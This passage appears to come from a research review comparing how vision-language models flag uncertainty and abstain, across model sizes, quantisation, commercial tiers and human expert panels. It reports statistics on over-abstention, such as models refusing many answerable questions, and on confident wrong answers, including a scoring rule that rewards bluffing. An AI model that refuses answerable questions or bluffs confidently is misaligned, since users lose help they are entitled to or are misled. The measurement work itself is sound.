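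Although there were 1,900 answers, this evidence is limited because the model was usually right. Ferdous highlights four conditions in which the gap between the two signals is larger than the margins of error, but the model got 99% of the photos right in each, so each of those AUROCs depends on a single wrong answer. Conditions with more errors are better evidence. The model made seven errors with the heaviest blur, where the AUROC was 0.57 for stated confidence and 0.96 for token probability. It made 13 with the worst glare, where the AUROCs were 0.69 and 0.91. So the gap is probably real for this model. SmolVLM's token probabilities scored between 0.54 and 0.96, with several results too imprecise to distinguish from chance.

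### Size and precision

In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) then ran the same kind of test on three versions of Qwen2-VL that all fit on a 16 GB graphics card. The table gives averages over the 19 conditions.

| Measure | 2B, 16-bit | 2B, 4-bit | 7B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Replies with a readable confidence | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
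| AUROC of token probability | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Quantising the 2B model lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 points. But its token probabilities became much less useful for detecting errors, and more than a third of its replies no longer contained a readable confidence estimate. Comparing the two versions on accuracy alone would miss both changes.

The 7B model followed the requested format every time, but its stated numbers were at or near chance in 8 of the 19 conditions, including all three levels of low light. Seifi and colleagues had also found that stated numbers stayed unreliable in larger models. A larger model may therefore fill in an "unknowns" field more reliably without being much better at deciding what belongs in it.

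Ferdous attributes the rise from 0.80 to 0.98 to size, since both models ran at 4 bits. But the 2B model already reached 0.95 at 16 bits, so a larger model could have gained at most 0.05 at that precision. Much of the apparent effect of size may come from quantisation damaging small models more than large ones. Testing a 7B model at 16 bits would have helped settle this, but it wasn't one of the three versions. The practical advice to prefer a large quantised model to a small one at higher precision doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

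Software could use these probabilities to decide when to hold back an answer. Ferdous set a cut-off for each model so that it answered 90% of the undamaged photos, then applied that cut-off to the damaged ones. Under the worst glare, the 4-bit 2B model answered 65% of the photos and got 12% of the full set wrong. The 7B model answered 44% and made no errors. On the darkest photos, the 7B model answered 39%, again without errors. It would have been right on 80% if it had answered them all, so the cut-off withheld about as many right answers as it let through.

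Neither experiment allowed the models to abstain, so they measure whether a warning signal exists, not whether a model would flag anything. The results for very dark photos also seem unreliable. The 16-bit 2B model got 22% of them right in one paper and 60% in the other, although both papers describe the same kind of photos and the same darkening.

### Smaller images

Of the six kinds of damage, shrinking a photo and enlarging it again was the closest to a low-resolution setting. This removes detail, but the encoder still receives a full-size image, whereas a cheaper service might give the encoder fewer patches.

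Ferdous found that shrinking each photo to 15% of its original width and height, the most severe level tested, reduced Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy from 99% to 92% and SmolVLM's from 97% to 92%. Qwen2-VL's token probabilities still had an AUROC of 0.95, while its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50. The loss of detail did little harm, but a dish is usually recognisable from its colours and overall shape. A switch 120 pixels wide would be 18 pixels wide at that scale, and its label would probably be illegible. Screenshots seem to be much more sensitive to lost detail, judging by GPT-5.4's gains on professional software when it could crop and enlarge the image.

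Lower resolution could also change what a model flags. Models tend to abstain more when information is obviously missing, so a model might say that a blurred label is unreadable but would not mention paleness that shrinking the image had erased.

### Commercial tiers

TRAPSBench, the benchmark of physics videos, includes models of several tiers from the same developers. In the table, the first three columns of figures are for the standard prompt, and the last is for the prompt that invited "I don't know".

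| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall | PECS | PECS when invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 65% | 3% | 0.018 | 0.224 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 64% | 12% | 0.071 | 0.402 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 69% | 9% | 0.057 | 0.388 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 70% | 10% | 0.064 | 0.400 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 72% | 18% | 0.126 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 65% | 34% | 0.199 | 0.376 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 49% | 0.292 | 0.467 |
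| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 35% | 0.224 | 0.448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 68% | 24% | 0.141 | 0.296 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 72% | 30% | 0.197 | 0.568 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 30% | 0.199 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 54% | 28% | 0.142 | 0.155 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct | 70% | 38% | 0.246 | 0.441 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Thinking | 66% | 29% | 0.180 | 0.446 |

GPT-5 Mini did far worse than GPT-5 Pro, mostly because it abstained on only 3% of the unanswerable items, while Pro abstained on 18%. Accuracy explains very little of the gap, since matching Pro's accuracy would raise Mini's PECS only from 0.018 to 0.020.

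In the Gemini 2.5 family, the cheaper model, Flash, scored higher overall than Pro. Flash was less accurate but abstained more often when it should have. More than half of the difference in their scores comes from the videos that stop too early, where Flash abstained on 42.7% and Pro on 10.9%.

Inviting the models to say "I don't know" nearly closed the gap between those two, but it didn't bring the lightest models to the level of the expensive ones. GPT-5 Mini still scored half as high as GPT-5 Pro. On the cut-off videos alone, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.034 with the invitation and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.600. A better prompt may not make up for a cheap model, so the two need to be tested together.

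Score differences of a few hundredths mean little here. Pramono and colleagues accessed the closed models through names that a developer can reassign to a newer version at any time. When they corrected errors in the benchmark and reran the models months later, the top-scoring model under the standard prompt changed from Qwen3-VL Instruct to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### More or less reasoning

Reasoning raised the PECS of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.199 to 0.292, but the reasoning version of the large Qwen3-VL model scored lower than the ordinary one, 0.180 against 0.246. GPT-5 showed no trend from no reasoning to high reasoning, and a smaller reasoning budget made no difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

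The Gemini result is the cleaner test, since it compares one model with reasoning switched on and off. Qwen's Thinking and Instruct versions are separate models, so their training may matter more than the reasoning text. Their scores are also almost equal when the prompt invites "I don't know". With that prompt, the Thinking version abstains on more of the unanswerable items than the Instruct version (74% against 66%), although it also makes more false abstentions. It can evidently abstain, but is less likely to when the prompt doesn't invite it. In addition, 24% of its sampled reasoning texts contained a doubt that the answer left out, compared with 20% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

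Evidence from text-only models is less favourable to reasoning. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions. On average, two reasoning models abstained 24% less than the ordinary models from which other developers had made them. Letting one of the reasoning models, s1, think for longer (up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512) raised its accuracy, but its abstention either stayed the same or fell. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

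All of these models are now old, but the results are more relevant to flagging than most, because the judge model counted any reply that expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing as an abstention. The judge, a small Llama model, agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

### Size on its own

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and found that size had almost no effect on average abstention. The average may hide opposite trends, since more accurate models tended to abstain more on maths problems that lacked necessary information but less on questions whose answers had changed since training. Madhusudhan and colleagues write that their results with images agree with the finding about size, but they tested only one model from each of three developers, so their experiment can't separate the effect of size from other differences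 between the models.

ConflictGUI, the benchmark of impossible phone instructions, offers a better comparison because Huang and colleagues ran three sizes of Qwen3-VL on it. The table shows how often each model correctly stopped.

| Model | Screen conflict | Screen conflict, told to check | Internal conflict, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.6% | 28.4% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13.2% | 42.2% | 39.4% |
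| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.4% | 36.6% | 47.0% |

When told to check, larger models did steadily better on instructions that contradicted themselves. When models had to compare the instruction with the screen, the middle size did best under both prompts. The 8B model was also better than the 32B model at refusing to locate things that weren't in a screenshot (19.2% against 12.8%, on items from VenusBench-GD). Extra parameters may therefore help a model reason about the wording more than they help it check the picture, but this evidence comes from only three sizes of one model.

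GPT-5 stopped on fewer of the screen conflicts than the smallest Qwen model when the prompt didn't include the instruction to check, but had the highest stopping rate of the ten models when it did. A test with just one prompt could therefore have made the expensive model look either more or less careful, depending on the prompt.

De Min and colleagues also report a smaller model scoring higher than a larger one on ProactiveBench, with 27.1% for InternVL3-1B and 12.7% for InternVL3-8B. This is poor evidence that the smaller model is more careful, because the benchmark rewards indiscriminate requests for help and gives no credit for "I do not know".

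### Possible reasons for the differences

If lighter models flag less because they lose visual detail, they should do about as well as heavier ones when the problem is in the question. GPT-5 Mini didn't. It abstained on 9.1% of TRAPSBench's false-premise questions and GPT-5 Pro on 23.8%, so lost detail can't be the whole explanation. For Gemini 3.1 it might be. Flash-Lite abstained on more of those questions than Pro did (64.7% against 54.6%), but on fewer of the cut-off videos (2.6% against 6.5%) and almost none of the videos with a wall (0.4% against 11.0%). That is how a model would behave if it handled language well but got less from the video, or attached less importance to what it saw. (These rates come from the original evaluation, before the benchmark was corrected.)

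Weaker instruction following explains the missing confidence numbers from SmolVLM and the quantised Qwen2-VL. It doesn't explain the uninformative numbers from the 7B model, which always followed the instruction. It is also a poor explanation for Flash-Lite's score of 0.034 on the cut-off videos, because Flash-Lite scored 0.288 on the videos with walls when given the same option to say "I don't know". It could therefore follow the instruction when it detected the gap.

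The explanation that training rewards answers has better support, because the effect appears between models of the same size. Kirichenko and colleagues examined Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released copies from several stages of training. Abstention mostly improved as the model learned from example replies and human preferences, then fell after a stage that rewarded answers a program could verify. On questions that left out necessary context, the type most like the greyed-out switch, abstention had already fallen sharply in the first stage. The researchers suggest that the training examples contained too few such questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that text-only reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't.

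On phone screens, training also seems to matter more than size. When told to check, the specialised agent UI-Venus-1.5-8B stopped on far fewer screen conflicts than the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B, which is about the same size. Differences in training would also explain why price isn't consistently linked to how often a model abstains, since an expensive model may have had more training that rewards answering, or more training in when to abstain.

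Finally, a less accurate model has more to be uncertain about. If a small model can't read a label that a large one can, "I can't tell" is a fair reply from the small model but overcautious from the large one, yet a benchmark scores both against the same answer key. Calibration error also depends on accuracy. For Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence, it was 0.09 on undamaged photos and 0.65 on the darkest ones, and nearly all of the increase came from the fall in accuracy, because the confidence barely changed. AUROC doesn't depend directly on the number of errors, but it does depend on how hard they are to detect. A large model may have only subtle errors left, which could be harder to detect. TRAPSBench avoids most of this problem because its unanswerable items are meant to be unanswerable for any viewer.

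### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To measure the effect of size, researchers would need models from one family with the same training, precision and reasoning setting. To separate size from quantisation, they would need both sizes at both precisions, and Ferdous had three of those four combinations. The prompt, the scoring and the number of image patches should also stay the same. Between TRAPSBench's two evaluations, however, Qwen3-VL 8B went from 4-bit to 16-bit precision, from 25 video frames to 16, and to a different way of choosing words, while the benchmark itself also changed. Most of the model's benefit from being invited to say "I don't know" disappeared, and nobody can tell which change was responsible.

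With matched screenshots, researchers could also ask each model which of two switches is paler, and report its flags separately for the cases it gets right. That would show whether a cheap model flags fewer ambiguous screenshots because it misses visual differences. They should compare models at the same rate of false flags. Distinguishing a model that flags 30% of ambiguous screenshots from one that flags 40% would take about 350 of them for each model, or fewer if both models are tested on the same ones.

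A person choosing between commercial products can't control for differences in training but can compare models on the same budget. A model that costs a fifth as much as another can answer the question and then check in a second call whether the screenshot was sufficient, usually for less in total. On TRAPSBench, adding the one-sentence invitation often raised the score more than moving to a higher tier. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.224 with the invitation, while GPT-5 Pro scored 0.126 without it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.296 with the invitation, compared with 0.199 for Gemini 3.1 Pro without it. The small Qwen3-VL model was the exception, scoring 0.155 with the invitation, below the large Instruct version's 0.246 without it.

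## Comparisons with careful human readers

Comparing models with one another can't show how much uncertainty a model should flag in a screenshot, because even the best model might flag too little or too much. A natural standard is what a careful person would flag in the same image, but people differ. Someone who manages company phones may know that a pale switch can mean a locked setting, while another user may not notice that it's pale. Careful readers also leave out irrelevant unknowns, such as the phone's battery health when the question is about backups. A human comparison should therefore measure people's false-flag rate as well as their recall.

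### Questions for a household robot

In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) first measured how often people ask unclear questions. They showed 50 non-experts first-person videos of indoor scenes, and each person wrote two questions for a robot about each of five videos. Two trained annotators then tried to answer all 500 questions using the videos. If neither could answer a question, it counted as one where a robot should abstain. If their answers conflicted, a senior expert decided whether the evidence was insufficient or an annotator had made a mistake, and any case that stayed unresolved also counted as one for abstention. This procedure classified 32.4% of the questions as calling for abstention. The participants had no practical need for the answers, so the rate in real homes could be quite different.

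Annotators wrote 1,636 new questions of five types for AbstainEQA, a benchmark presented at the CVPR 2026 conference. The researchers paired these with 1,636 answerable questions from an earlier dataset. The table shows abstention recall for people, Gemini 2.5 Pro (the best of the six models tested) and GPT-5.

| Reason to abstain | Example | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
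| The video lacks the evidence | Who put the vase on the table? | 99.1% | 86.3% | 51.9% |
| The robot would have to touch something | What is inside the closed box? | 98.7% | 60.9% | 25.1% |
| The question assumes something false | What is the teddy bear made of? (There is no teddy bear.) | 94.2% | 39.7% | 13.2% |
| Several objects fit the description | What is on the white cabinet? (There are several.) | 88.6% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
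| The answer is a matter of taste | Is the painting beautiful? | 75.2% | 15.1% | 13.4% |
| All types | | 91.2% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

The questions about several matching objects are the closest to an ambiguous cue, and they have the widest gap between people and Gemini. The scoring may exaggerate that gap, because the judge model counted a request for clarification as abstention, but not an answer to one interpretation with a disclaimer. An answer such as "The cabinet by the window has a lamp on it, but there are two others" would have failed, although it flags the ambiguity.

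People did worst on questions of taste, where the answer key is also the most debatable. Many people will say whether they find a painting beautiful, and it seems odd to count that as an error.

The models also had no instruction to abstain in that comparison. Wu and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, telling three models to abstain whenever the evidence was insufficient. The false abstention rates below are calculated from their published precision and recall, given that half of the questions were answerable.

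| | Recall, no instruction | Recall, told to abstain | False abstention, told to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 86.5% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5 | 22.2% | 69.6% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.8% | 76.3% | 19.3% |
| People (two separate results) | 91.2% | 92.0% | 5.5% |

The instruction closed more than half of the gap in recall, but people still did better on both rates. If 32.4% of everyday questions called for abstention, about 89% of people's abstentions would be right, compared with 75% of GPT-5's and 43% of Claude's. (People also seem to be well ahead on MM-AQA, where their estimated MCC is about 0.83 and the best system's is 0.344.)

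Human annotators then checked whether the models' stated reasons for abstaining matched the actual problem. GPT-5's did in 82.7% of cases, Gemini's in 78.1% and Claude's in 67.1%. A user who acted on Claude's explanation would therefore look for the wrong problem about a third of the time.

The human score may overstate how well people notice gaps in what they see. A simple classifier given only the text of each question was right about whether to abstain 85.9% of the time, almost as often as a Qwen model fine-tuned with the videos (86.5%). People can use the wording too. They can tell without the video that a question about beauty is a matter of taste, but the wording of "Is automatic backup on?" gives no such hint.

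### Radiologists and the "I don't know" option

RadLE 2.0 (July 2026), developed by a laboratory at Ashoka University in India, compares 16 models with a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. The laboratory has announced a full paper, but for now the results come from a news report, The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

For each case, the reader gives a diagnosis with a confidence rating from 0 to 4, or answers "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earns full points if it is right and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores 0. The maximum score is 2,000 points, or 10 per case.

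Suppose two readers each get 120 of the 200 cases right, and both give every answer at full confidence. The first gets 20 wrong and says "I don't know" to the other 60, for a score of 1,200 − 200 = 1,000. The second never declines and gets 80 wrong, for a score of 1,200 − 800 = 400. Their accuracy is the same, but the second reader makes four times as many confident misdiagnoses.

The radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, or 4.9 and 3.8 points per case. Even the radiologists scored less than half the maximum. A score like this could easily change by 100 points on a different set of 200 similar cases. The radiologists' lead is probably real, but a gap of a few dozen points between two models would be weak evidence that one is better.

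Different models led on other measures. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, nearly level with the radiologists. It didn't lead on the confidence-weighted score, probably because it was too confident when it was wrong. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led on a handover index, which combines the reliability of the answers a model gives on its own, the share of cases it handles alone, and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist. A hospital might prefer Gemini for suggesting diagnoses that a radiologist will check, and Muse Spark for sorting out which scans need a radiologist.

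Models trained specifically for medicine didn't abstain more often. The Decoder reports that they and the open-weight models tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. Similarly, among the phone agents tested on ConflictGUI, the model that did best on feasible tasks almost never stopped when a task was impossible.

If gains and losses match at every confidence level, RadLE's scoring encourages bluffing, as confidence-weighted scores can, because anyone more than 50% sure does best by claiming full confidence. A confident misdiagnosis would also lose only as many points as a confident correct diagnosis gains, which seems too lenient for medicine. If a wrong answer lost three times as many points, the two readers in the example would score 600 and −1,200.

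### What a panel of experts can show

A panel of human readers can show that people can do a task with the same images and rules as the model. If radiologists can make a diagnosis from a scan and a model can't, the scan must contain usable evidence. Experts can also expose a bad answer key by rejecting it.

The result depends on the human readers' training, though. On the first version of the benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro got 51% of cases right, trainees 45% and board-certified radiologists 83%, according to Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. The radiologists' 988.7 isn't a whole number, which suggests that it is an average over several people and so hides how much they differed.

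Medical images are an imperfect stand-in for screenshots. Each RadLE case has a diagnosis that a sufficiently good reader could name, so "I don't know" usually reflects the reader's limits, whereas the image of the greyed-out switch doesn't contain the answer. Radiologists also learn to express doubt in their reports, and people get no comparable training in reading settings pages. Reading a scan takes long practice, while one sentence can explain what a greyed-out control means by convention. The laboratory also picked unusually difficult cases, so neither the models' error rates nor the radiologists' would carry over even to ordinary scans.

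### Images that are ambiguous by degrees

Both benchmarks use a fixed answer key and don't measure how unclear each image is. In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2025) varied how unclear the images were by adding increasing amounts of noise, blur or other damage to 1,000 photographs. They had six models, including GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Qwen, sort the images into ten categories such as cat and automobile. These models are now old.

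With the plain prompt, accuracy fell as the damage increased. Llama 3.2, for example, labeled one very noisy image of a cat as a dog. When asked to return "unknown" for ambiguous images, the models rejected more of the heavily damaged ones and were much more accurate on the rest.

Wang and Nalisnick attribute the wrong guesses to strict instruction following. A model told to choose one of ten categories chooses one, even if none fits well. In a related test, they gave a small Qwen model a drawing of random lines and asked whether this ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) was normal. The model described the waves of a regular heartbeat and answered "normal". When the prompt allowed it to reject the image, it replied that the lines didn't look like an ECG.

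A person would probably have objected without being given permission, because the request assumes that the picture is an ECG. Obedience is therefore a plausible explanation, but the experiment changed the prompt and not the training, so it can't separate obedience from other causes, such as training that rewards answers. If obedience were the whole cause, telling a model to list unknowns should be enough to make it list the ones it has detected.

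When allowed to reject images, GPT-4o-mini was very poor at distinguishing genuine ECGs from drawings of random lines. It rejected all 500 drawings, but its precision of 0.36 implies that it also rejected about 890 of the 1,000 genuine ECGs.

Damage is only a rough proxy for human doubt, since people may still recognise a cat in a noisy image. Wang and Nalisnick measured doubt directly using Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy images that volunteers have sorted by shape, with a record of how far they agreed on each one. On 5,000 of these images, the models' accuracy fell as the volunteers' disagreement rose, but allowing the models to answer "unknown" helped only slightly. Their confidence, estimated from repeated answers, stayed about the same as disagreement rose.

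Some of the fall in accuracy is unavoidable. If volunteers split 55 to 45 over a galaxy, one more volunteer would match the majority only about 55% of the time. The flat confidence is stronger evidence of a problem, because a calibrated model should have lower confidence on images that divide people. Wang and Nalisnick suspect that the models lack the knowledge of galaxies needed to detect the ambiguity, and they repeat this view in the journal version, *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (2026). A model that lacks knowledge of greyed-out controls could have equal confidence on a pale switch and a normal one for the same reason.

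### When careful readers disagree

If six of ten careful people flagged the pale switch on the backup page, a benchmark with yes-or-no labels would record the switch as ambiguous and discard the disagreement.

Scoring against the majority label penalises a model that correctly predicts how much readers disagree. Suppose one model predicts the actual share of readers who will flag a cue, and another predicts with certainty that every reader will give the majority answer. The table gives each model's Brier score (lower is better), first against the majority label and then averaged over the ten readers' individual answers. Each cell lists the model that predicts the share first.

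| Readers who flag the cue | Majority label | Score against the majority label | Score against all ten readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | Ambiguous | 0.01 / 0 | 0.09 / 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | Ambiguous | 0.16 / 0 | 0.24 / 0.40 |
| 4 of 10 | Clear | 0.16 / 0 | 0.24 / 0.40 |

Scoring against the majority label always favours the model that claims certainty. This hardly matters when nine readers agree, but it matters a lot when they are nearly evenly split, which is when a reader most needs the model to express doubt. The label also flips when the number of flags drops from six to four.

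Small panels also make majority labels unreliable. If 60% of all careful readers would flag the switch, most members of a three-person panel would fail to flag it 35% of the time. Recorded proportions are noisy too, since six flags from ten readers are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 30% to 85%. But if researchers keep every individual answer and average over many images, much of that noise cancels out, so a few readers per image can be enough to compare models.

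A yes-or-no label is still useful when software has to decide whether to show a warning, but the right cut-off isn't necessarily half of the readers. Under the break-even rule, the software should flag any cue with more than a 25% chance of mattering if a missed flag does three times as much harm as a needless one. If the share of readers who flag a cue is a fair guide to that chance, the software should flag a cue even when only four in ten readers would.

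The share of readers who list the pale switch is a poor guide if the others didn't notice the cue. Researchers could check by pointing to the switch afterwards and asking whether it should be on the list. If everyone says yes, the original six out of ten measured how easy the cue was to notice, and a model that flags it has done better than a typical careful reader. If the other four had noticed the paleness and still think it doesn't matter, the readers disagree about whether the switch belongs on the list.

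Disagreement about the answer also differs from disagreement about whether to flag it. All ten readers might answer "on" while doubting it, and votes like those in Galaxy Zoo would record complete agreement. A panel for screenshots would therefore have to record each person's answer and doubts separately.
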